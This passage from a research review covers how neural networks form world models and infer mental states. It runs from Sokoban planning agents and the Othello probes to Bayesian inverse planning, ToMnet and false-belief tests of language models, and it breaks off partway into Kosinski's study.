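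To test whether the agent follows the arrows in these examples, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They changed its memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table gives the success rates in percent, for 200 levels of each type.

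| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe patterns worked much better than the random ones in every layer. But random patterns often succeeded too, so disturbing the memory of the short route is sometimes enough to change the agent's choice. The random patterns' success rates also varied widely between sets. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where random patterns almost never worked.

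Bush and colleagues also tested the agent at 50 points early in its training. It began to benefit reliably from extra waiting time only once the probes could read the two concepts well. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan.

### How the plan works

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another network of the same design on harder levels. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walks in circles before a push it can't undo. The decoded plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the network seems to have learned to make extra time for planning.

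Their interventions had more mixed results. They tried to change single moves in ordinary difficult levels, rather than choose between two prepared routes. Changing the plan for a box altered its movement as intended in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 83% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box. For the agent's own path, the corresponding rates were only 7% and 21%. The plan for the boxes seems to drive most of the agent's behaviour.

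Taufeeque and colleagues doubt that the network searches in the usual sense of generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They looked for a stored value for each plan and didn't find one. They have low confidence in this conclusion, because the network might compare plans in a way their probes missed.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. They found that probes weren't necessary. Of the 96 numbers that the three layers store for each square, 59 directly represent planned movements. A high value for "right" at some square means that a box or the agent will move right from there. The network builds and revises its plan as follows:

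1. It marks first moves next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend each path by one square at a time. A planned move to the right activates "right" in the next square to the right, and other weights extend paths backward from the targets in the same way. Weaker weights allow turns, so the network prefers to go straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path.
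4. The same weights carry these negative values back along the path and erase its last few moves, so another route can take over.
5. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Step 4 explains how the network can abandon a bad route without calculating each plan's value. The network also keeps separate records for near and distant moves, so it can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

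Several tests support this account. When the researchers erased what the network remembered in the 59 path numbers, its success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 numbers lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path numbers lowered it by 41.3%, so the amount erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Changing the path numbers for boxes redirected the agent in 86% of cases. The researchers also multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level because longer paths no longer faded. The researchers found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

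### A plan, a world model or both?

The arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded are a plan. They describe what will happen if the agent follows this plan, but not what would happen if it pushed a box the other way. The successor representation's counts of expected visits are limited in the same way.

But an agent that relies on such counts has to relearn them when someone blocks its route, whereas the Sokoban agent replans from the board in front of it. Bush and colleagues show examples in which walls appear or disappear during a level and the agent changes its plan to match.

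To plan, the agent needs information about what pushes do. The weights that extend a path encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it, and the negative values encode what blocks it. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "part of a learned transition model". The agent therefore has a plan in its activations and a partial world model in the process that makes the plan. Researchers have also decoded state representations from networks trained on records of board games, but those describe only the current position.

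What the Sokoban network learns is still much less than the world model in an agent like DreamerV3, which can predict what the agent will observe after any action. The Sokoban network has no separate predictor of this kind, so it counts as model-free. Its knowledge of the rules is also fixed in its weights, so if boxes started to slide two squares with each push, the agent would probably need more training before it could plan well again.

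Sokoban may also be an unusually easy place to learn to plan. Its rules are the same on every square and involve only neighbouring squares, and the network's memory and weights are structured the same way. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more ordinary image network that played Sokoban, and in the original type of network when it played a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment that suits it less well.

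## Do language models represent the world their text describes?

The Sokoban agent could see the board, and training rewarded it for solving levels. A language model receives only text, and its basic training only teaches it to predict the next token. Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that pursue goals, so it doesn't settle whether such a model learns about the world the text describes.

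### Why next-token prediction might teach a world model

Zhu points out that text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so predicting it can teach a model several things. Take the sentence "The vacuum's bin was full, so Maria emptied it over the carpet, and dust went everywhere." Predicting the ending requires information about what emptying a bin does, which is what a transition function provides. Predicting "emptied it" requires information about what people do with full bins, which is closer to a policy. If the sentence began with the dust and then explained it, predicting the explanation would require inferring an action from its result.

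A model can often predict the next word without representing the world the text describes. For example, "dust" is a likely word after "vacuum", "emptied" and "carpet", whatever the story is about. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the concern that language models memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process that produced the text. A rule that predicts "dust" from those three words would fail if the story had said earlier that the vacuum had picked up only confetti. But if such stories are rare, correcting the rule would hardly reduce the model's average error, so training may leave it in place.

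With ordinary text, it is hard to tell which of the two a model has learned because nobody has a record of what is true after each sentence, but a board game provides such a record after each move.

### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The training data did not include the rules or any picture of the board. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

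The network had not simply memorised games. When the researchers removed every training game that began with one opening, which accounts for about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes misclassified only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network.

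To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on that board, while the new ones averaged 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

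*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the pattern a linear probe would need to detect for "black" reverses every turn. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy reached 99.6%. They could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a single pattern to the activations, which worked as well as the original, more complicated method.

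The network therefore meets the conditions Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later set out for having a state representation: the representation is learned, the designers did not train for it directly, and it affects the output. The network also represents some information about the effects of actions. Nanda and colleagues found a separate record of which discs the latest move had flipped, and editing that record changed the predicted moves too.

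### A board built from local rules

The network has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't replay the game one move per layer. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an online analysis of the same network, argues that the network works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to C4, and D4 and E4 are occupied, then D4 belongs to that player. This is often true, but it fails if the line of discs doesn't end in another of the player's discs. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a general method. In the comments, one reader suggested that a collection of heuristics may be close to the best a network of this design can do.

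This reply concerns how the network computes the board. A board assembled from local rules is still a state representation if the network uses it to choose moves. But local rules are more likely to fail in unusual games. The experiment with impossible boards doesn't address this, because it tested only how the network chooses moves from the board, not how it computes the board from the list of earlier moves.

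The network also doesn't always need the whole board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predictions in late games, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to combine more than one method.

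Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned to make legal moves, and their internal representations were up to 99% similar. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models learned a representation of the board. It is still weaker evidence than a successful intervention, because models trained on the same games could also learn the same shortcuts.

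The models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. On games from human championships, GPT-2's error rate rose from 5.6% for one move to 28.1% for two. If the second move had been as easy as the first, only about 11% of pairs would have contained an error. Models that had already learned ordinary language often did worse at Othello than models trained from scratch.

### Good predictions from a wrong map

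Another way to test for a world model is to check whether a network's predictions are consistent with any single world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, does this for networks trained on taxi routes, which are written as sequences of turns. The tests rest on a result from the theory of computation, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which identifies a state by what can happen next. They check two things:

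- Compression: if two routes end at the same intersection, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two routes end at different intersections, the network should allow some continuations after one route that it rules out after the other, and these should match the real streets.

The length of the continuations matters. Two intersections a mile apart may both allow a driver to turn left, turn right or go straight, so the next turn won't distinguish them. A longer sequence of turns will distinguish them if it leads to a dead end from only one of them.

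A network trained on random routes scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues looked only at the next turn, but 50% when they used continuations of any length. The lower score means that the sequences of turns the network predicted as possible from an intersection often depended on how the taxi had reached it. No real city works like that, so the network's predictions implied a wrong street map, even though they were individually good.

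The researchers also forced detours by replacing the network's chosen move with another legal one. They applied the same tests to the Othello networks. The network trained on random games passed and kept playing almost perfectly after detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Yet Li and colleagues had read the board from the championship network with an error of only about 9%, so a mostly readable board doesn't guarantee legal play in unfamiliar positions.

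Expert players avoid most legal moves, so a single detour can lead to a position unlike any in the training games. The championship network also trained on only about 110,000 games instead of 20 million, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), also by Vafa and colleagues, applies a different test to physics. The researchers trained a network on the orbits of planets until it predicted them accurately. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is:

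F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network already represented orbits in these terms, it should need only a few examples to give correct forces elsewhere. To find out what it had learned instead, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, and the law it produced was "nonsensical".

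This shows that the network had not learned Newton's mechanics, but it may have learned some other general model. Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them with a force, and a network can likewise predict the rest of an elliptical orbit without representing the force that causes it.

### Language models as simulators

Each of these networks learned from a single kind of sequence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested general language models by having them simulate an environment. An agent takes an action, such as opening a drawer, and the language model writes what happens next. The table shows the percentage of replies that exactly matched the real environment's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall among the seven models that received only instructions. Qwen2.5-7B is a much smaller model that the researchers trained on recorded interactions, tens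 of thousands or more for each environment.

| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

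General language models can therefore predict many of the effects of actions, but training on real outcomes makes their predictions much more accurate. Exact matching understates their accuracy, because an event can have several correct descriptions. On StableToolBench, the trained model's replies were exact matches only 49% of the time, but they scored 79% on a measure of shared words.

The trained model scored almost perfectly in ALFWorld and SciWorld partly because it started with a full description of the scene, including the contents of closed drawers. In WebShop, it had to invent the search results. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy there to the variety of possible results, but the missing information probably matters too.

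To test longer simulations, they had agents complete whole tasks inside the trained simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's normal success rate. A ratio of 1 means actions chosen in the simulation work as well as those chosen in the real environment. The average was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop.

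Even 0.67 is better than the single-step accuracy suggests. If each reply in WebShop had an independent 79% chance of being exactly right, only about 10% of ten-step simulations would contain no errors. Many errors must therefore have been harmless, such as different wording or a wrong detail about a product the agent didn't want. The important errors seem to have been in the search results. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

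The simulator was also less reliable for weak agents. It had learned from GPT-4o's behaviour, and they made mistakes that GPT-4o rarely made. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, training on recordings from four different agents raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four. Robots' world models have the same weakness when all their training data comes from experts.

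An imperfect simulator can still be useful. In WebShop, an agent can't undo a purchase, so agents in the experiment could simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to four checks, Claude's success rate rose from 61% to 65% and GPT-5's from 51% to 54%. Allowing up to 50 checks removed most of these gains.

### Learning from the consequences of actions

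If language models know less about consequences than they could, training an agent to predict the results of its own actions might help it act. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start with recordings of an expert. At each step of a recording, the language model proposes several other actions, and the researchers carry them out and save what happens. While booking a flight, for example, the model might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The model then trains to predict these results by minimising:

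L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

This is ordinary next-token prediction, with the state s and the action a as the text so far and the resulting state s′ as the continuation. The same model then learns to imitate the expert. It doesn't predict the next state when it acts, so any benefit from learning to predict states has to come through the policy.

In a second method, called self-reflection, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the results of the actions it proposed, and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. For example, it might write that a $30 red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget, while the expert's $15 blue shirt does not. The model then learns to produce the explanation together with the expert's action. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

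| Environment | Imitation only | Predicting results first | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |

Prediction and self-reflection both beat imitation in all eight environments that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the advantage remained after further reinforcement learning in the three where they tried it. Prediction helped a lot in WebShop, where the site responds to actions in regular ways. Self-reflection helped more with trip planning, where the agent has to satisfy many constraints at once. The researchers also trained the model to prefer the expert's action over its own proposals without showing it the results of those actions. This raised success in WebShop only to 53.1%, so the model seems to have learned something from seeing the results.

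*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) changes how the model learns to predict. Next-token training penalises a prediction for using the wrong words even if it describes the right event. In this method, the language model reasons about an action, writes a prediction and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to what really happened:

1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ

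E is a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, ŝ is the predicted state, and s is the real one. The cosine is close to 1 when the lists for the two states point in nearly the same direction. The threshold τ is set at 0.2 for ALFWorld. The agent doesn't need expert recordings or information about whether it completed the task. The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld and on τ²-Bench, where the agent is a customer-service representative who can use software tools.

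| | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after | τ²-Bench, before | τ²-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, by the training reward | 16.8 | 76.2 | 18.9 | 73.8 |
| Correct predictions, by human judges | 11 | 67 | 13 | 61 |
| Tasks completed | 13.0 | 32.6 | 31.9 | 38.8 |

The human judges didn't know which model had made each prediction, so their scores show that the model hadn't just learned to exploit the reward. Another version trained on the same data but was rewarded only for using the right format. It completed 15.1% of tasks in ALFWorld and 32.2% in τ²-Bench, so most of the improvement came from learning to predict.

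Task success rose much less than prediction accuracy. After training, the ALFWorld agent predicted about three quarters of results correctly but still failed two thirds of its tasks, which also require choosing a good sequence of actions. Direct reinforcement learning on task success worked far better in ALFWorld, reaching a success rate of 81.0%. Learning to predict first raised the success rate to 87.9% in ALFWorld and from 38.0% to 43.7% on τ²-Bench.

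The same experiments cast some doubt on plain next-token training as a way to teach consequences. Used alone, it cut success in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 2.8%. The researchers also reproduced the method from *Agent Learning via Early Experience* that combines prediction with imitation of an expert. This method scored 83.1% in ALFWorld, compared with 82.5% for imitation alone, and made no clear difference on τ²-Bench. The original paper had reported a gain of 4.7 points in ALFWorld for the same language model.

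One reason may be that an environment's text contains a lot of noise. A web page might include a random product code, which no model can predict. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate how strongly each token affects training. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual loss pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − p, so a product code with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Their alternative loss uses a strength of p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the same code. With this loss and two other changes, they trained a model to predict results and earn rewards at the same time. This raised a Qwen2.5-7B agent's success rate over reinforcement learning alone, from 66.5% to 70.5% in WebShop and from 77.6% to 80.6% in ALFWorld. The gains were smaller with a stronger reinforcement learning method.

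### State and consequences

The evidence for state representation comes from examining a network's internals. Learning to predict sequences of Othello moves was enough for a network to form a record of the board and use it, but the network played reliably in unfamiliar positions only when it had learned from an enormous variety of games. Language models' outputs show that they can predict consequences to a useful degree, and much better after training on real outcomes. However, none of the agent studies examined the models' internals to see whether those predictions came from a consistent record of the kitchen or the shop. A model could predict most results correctly and still have an inconsistent internal record, like the taxi network's map.

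Some of these consequences are things people say. In τ²-Bench, about 40% of the states the agent learned to predict were replies from a customer played by another language model. In one example, the agent had sent instructions for checking a phone's settings. Before predicting the reply, it considered that the customer might find the settings correct, find them wrong or not find them. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports no separate accuracy for customers' replies, so the overall figure of 73.8% doesn't show how well the agent predicted them.

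## How can a machine infer what someone believes and wants?

What a customer says next depends on what they believe and want, but a customer-service agent can observe only what they do. Cognitive scientists have written programs that infer people's beliefs and desires from their actions. Every step in these programs is explicit, so they are a useful standard of comparison for language models.

### Reasoning backwards from an action

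An explicit model of a mind is a program that generates behaviour. The version in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) has five parts:

- a probability for each goal the person might have
- a probability for each state the world might start in
- a rule for how the person's beliefs change with what they observe
- a rule for how the person chooses actions, given those beliefs and a goal
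- a transition function for what the actions do

Run forwards, the program predicts what a person with certain beliefs and goals will do. An observer can also run it backwards, by asking which beliefs and desires would have made an observed action likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, base this method on a principle of rationality, the expectation that people choose efficient ways to get what they want, given what they believe. The reasoning uses Bayes' rule:

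P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

Suppose Nadia keeps coffee in the left cupboard and tea in the right one, and her flatmate swaps them. Nadia wants coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4. Whichever she wants, there is a 0.8 chance that she hasn't noticed the swap. 90% of the time, she goes to the cupboard where she thinks the drink is. This time, she opens the left cupboard.

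| Nadia wants | She thinks the coffee is | Probability before | Chance she opens left | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | left (mistaken) | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.432 | 0.79 |
| Coffee | right | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Tea | left (mistaken) | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.06 |
| Tea | right | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.13 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.548. The probability that Nadia wants coffee rises from 0.6 to 0.81. An observer who assumed she knew about the swap would reason that the left cupboard holds tea, and would put the probability of coffee at 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.14.

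If she then sees the tea, shuts the door and opens the right cupboard, the probability that she wants coffee rises to 0.97. The probability that she started with a mistaken belief rises from 0.85 after her first action to 0.96.

The 90% is a simple case of a common formula, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βU). U is how good the person expects the action to be, and β sets how reliably they choose the action they expect to be better. If the cupboard she thinks is correct is worth 1 point more than the other, a β of 2.2 gives a 90% chance that she chooses it. If β were 0, she would choose at random, and a machine could infer nothing from her actions.

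### Comparing the models with people

The 2009 models assumed that people's beliefs match the facts, so they would make the same mistake as the observer who arrived at 0.14. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues removed this assumption and tested the resulting model on animations of a student looking for lunch.

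In one animation, the student can see a Korean food truck but walks past it to look behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there, turns round and goes back to the Korean one. Both the model and people who watched the animation inferred that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, though no Mexican truck appears.

Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for lunch and judged where three food carts must be. The table shows the correlations between each model's answers and the average human judgement.

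| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes all beliefs are true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only cues from movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that assumed true beliefs was also worse at judging desires, as in the cupboard example. The movement cues, such as whether the student was walking towards a truck, predicted people's belief judgements as well as the full model did. But the researchers had to fit 10 cue weights to the participants' answers, and then 48 new ones for the second experiment, while they fitted only β for the full model.

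The 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within a type, people's desire ratings hardly varied, and the model did not predict the small differences that remained. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the student's path made no sense for a rational person.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers. They can't measure accuracy about real desires, because the student is a triangle on a screen and has none. Baker and colleagues point out that people may expect others to be more rational than they really are. If so, a model could match the observers perfectly and still be wrong about the person they were watching.

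The computation this method needs also grows quickly with the number of possible worlds. For the carts, the program had to plan for 24 possible worlds and for each belief the person might start with. If ten objects could each be in five places, there would be almost 10 million arrangements. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) stores a separate set of probabilities for each object, which in this case would take only 50 numbers. Other systems, which *Who Knows What* (2026) reviews, keep the Bayesian structure but use a language model to estimate how likely an action would be, given a belief and a goal. This saves programmers from writing that rule by hand, but the answer is only as accurate as those estimates.

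### A network that learned to predict other agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict agents' behaviour without building in the assumption that agents have beliefs or plan rationally. ToMnet has three parts. One summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, another summarises what the agent has done so far in the current one, and the third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

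The agents moved around small grids and could see only the squares near them. They had to reach a star before collecting their favourite object. In 10% of cases, the objects changed places when an agent reached the star. If this happened out of view, the agent went back to where it had last seen its favourite, as Sally returns to her basket in the Sally-Anne test.

ToMnet could see the whole grid, so it had to separate what had changed from what the agent could know. It predicted that agents would react to nearby changes and mostly ignore distant ones. When the researchers mixed agents with different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from past behaviour roughly how far each could see. But it did not learn a sharp boundary, and it overestimated how much agents would react to changes outside their view.

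ToMnet showed the same pattern even when objects never moved during its training, so it can't have simply memorised how agents react to swaps. Even without swaps, the agents' behaviour depended on what they had seen, which may be how the network learned to ignore changes the agents couldn't see. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that watching competent agents with a limited view can be enough to learn that agents act on their own picture of the world.

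These predictions are about actions, so they don't show that ToMnet stores beliefs separately. In another experiment, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. It correctly predicted that agents with narrower fields of view would report false beliefs more often. But this method needs a record of each agent's beliefs, which nobody has for people. The reports also didn't affect what the agents did.

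### Opponent modelling

An agent that plays against others can use such predictions to choose its own moves. Reinforcement learning researchers call this opponent modelling, even when the other agent is a partner. Opponent modelling is useful partly because other agents learn too. If an opponent changes its strategy, the same move in the same position has different results, so from the first agent's point of view the transition function has changed. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) gives this as the reason many systems learn to predict other agents as an extra task.

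Knowing an opponent's goal doesn't always help. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) had two agents compete for food on a grid that each could see only part of. They gave a version of the deep Q-network an extra input, a map of where the opponent was probably heading. A separate network learned to produce this map from earlier games, in which they labelled each stretch of movement with the food the opponent eventually reached.

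With one-step updates like those of Q-learning, some training runs of the plain agent failed badly in three of four settings, but no runs of the agent with the opponent model did. The opponent model's advantage carried over to a new opponent that also went after food. It disappeared when food was plentiful. It also disappeared when the opponent simply chased the agent, because the opponent's goal was then obvious.

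The researchers then blanked out the goal map after training. Where food was plentiful and close together, the agent kept its advantage without the map, so the opponent model had mainly helped there by making training more stable. Where food was scattered, the agent still relied on the map, and more so when it could see less.

Agents may also learn to adapt to others without a separate module. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) tested agents in Overcooked, a cooking game for two, with partners they had never met. Agents with memory that had trained with partners of varied ability delivered 9.43 soups per game. Those that had trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08. The scores show that the first group adapted to new partners. Adapting this way requires some record of how a partner behaves, but not of what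 the partner believes.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In level-k reasoning, as *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) explains, a level-0 player follows some basic rule, and a player at each higher level chooses the best response to the level below. Suppose Nadia's flatmate wants to hide biscuits from her, and she looks in the left cupboard out of habit (level 0). If he expects this, he hides them on the right (level 1). If she expects that, she looks on the right (level 2), and if he expects her to, he hides them on the left (level 3). A higher level is not always better, because if the flatmate reasons at level 3 while Nadia acts out of habit, he puts the biscuits where she looks.

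When players also have private information, each has to consider what the other believes. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) defines such beliefs in levels. A level-0 belief gives a probability for each state of the world. A level-1 belief gives a probability for each combination of a world state and a level-0 model of the other player, and so on.

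If a player considers M possible models at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of Mˡ single-agent problems, because every model of the other player contains its own set of models. With ten models, that is about 10 problems at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. If everyone can see everything, *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of levels.

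Nested beliefs are difficult even to write down. The flatmate's belief that the biscuits are on the left is one number between 0 and 1. Nadia's belief about that number is a curve over all its possible values, and his belief about her curve has to cover all possible curves. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) proves that no program can represent every belief of this last kind in full.

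Programs therefore use approximations. The simulated opponents in *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) summarise their estimates of lower levels with averages, variances and weights. They need 2 numbers at level 0, 13 at level 1 and 37 at level 2. A prediction of the opponent's next move can't replace these numbers. Two opponents that give the same probability now may change it by different amounts after the next round, because they reached it by different reasoning.

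### Predicting behaviour directly or through beliefs and desires

A program can predict people's actions directly from their past actions, or it can first estimate what they believe and want and then predict what someone with those beliefs and desires would do. In familiar situations, the two methods can give the same predictions.

Suppose a program has watched Nadia make coffee 100 times before the swap, and she opened the left cupboard on 90 of them. After the swap, it predicts a 90% chance that she will open the left cupboard. This is correct if she doesn't know about the swap, so the program passes a false-belief test without representing any belief. If her flatmate tells her about the swap, the correct prediction for the left cupboard falls to 10%, but the program still predicts 90%.

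A better direct predictor could learn from other households that people who watch a swap go to the new place, and it would then pass both versions of the test. To distinguish it from a program that uses beliefs, we need a situation its records don't cover. In Baker and colleagues' account, beliefs come from what people perceive and what they believed before, and they cause actions. We could therefore change how Nadia finds out about the swap, for example by leaving a note on the fridge, or change what she has to do, for example by having a guest ask her where the coffee is. When a program with a variable for her belief updates that variable, its predictions of where she will look, what she will tell the guest and what will surprise her all change, whereas a direct predictor needs relevant experience of each.

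Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, compared the two methods in a simulated town with 24 destinations, such as places to eat. All were open, but some walkers believed that certain ones were closed. The researchers trained several networks to predict where a walker was going, then tested them on combinations of false beliefs that had not appeared in training. The table shows the percentage of each network's first guesses that were right.

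| Network | Known walkers, half the path | Known walkers, whole path | New walkers, half the path | New walkers, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, current path only | 25.8 | 42.5 | 27.5 | 43.8 |
| Direct, with past behaviour | 26.3 | 41.3 | 28.3 | 41.5 |
| Direct, also trained to estimate beliefs and desires | 28.5 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 44.9 |
| Through beliefs and desires | 34.4 | 51.9 | 38.0 | 55.9 |

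The last two networks learned from the same information about beliefs and desires. The last one could predict the destination using only the current path and its estimates of the walker's beliefs and desires, while the other could use anything it had extracted from past behaviour. The restriction seems to have helped with unfamiliar beliefs.

It is less clear that the belief estimates caused the improvement. The network was poor at identifying which places a walker thought were closed. On the standard tests, which used familiar combinations of beliefs, removing the belief estimates changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing the desire estimates lowered it substantially.

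The researchers also tested a hand-written inverse planner with the walkers' method of choosing routes built in. Halfway along the path, it was right 34% of the time for known walkers and 40% for new ones, about the same as the network that used beliefs and desires. Given the whole path, it was right 94% of the time, far more often than any of the networks.

The explicit estimates also let the researchers test what the network predicts a walker would do with different beliefs or desires. When they replaced a walker's estimated desires halfway along the path with a desire for another kind of place, such as somewhere to eat, the predicted probability of going to a place of that kind rose by 34 percentage points on average. Marking the walker's destination as closed in the belief estimates reliably lowered its predicted probability. But the network did not consistently shift the lost probability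 to other places of the same kind, even though a walker who wanted lunch would go somewhere else to eat.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that mental-state models could be most useful in rare situations, where there is little past behaviour to learn from. But he notes that a machine also has to learn its theory of other people from observations, unless someone builds it in. ToMnet shows that how a system is trained doesn't determine whether it models mental states. It was trained only to predict behaviour, but it made the right kind of prediction about swaps it had never seen. A language model is also trained to predict what comes next, so we can't tell from its training alone whether it models mental states.

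## What do false-belief tests show about language models?

Researchers have mostly studied whether language models model mental states by examining the models' output. They started with the false-belief tasks that psychologists give to children, because these are short, have a right answer and are easy to put into words. The best-known results come from 2023 and 2024 and concern models that are now far out of date, but researchers designed most later tests in response to those results.

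### Forty new stories

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 11 language models 40 false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks for the study. Half follow the pattern of Sally and her marble. The other half involve a container with the wrong label. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside.

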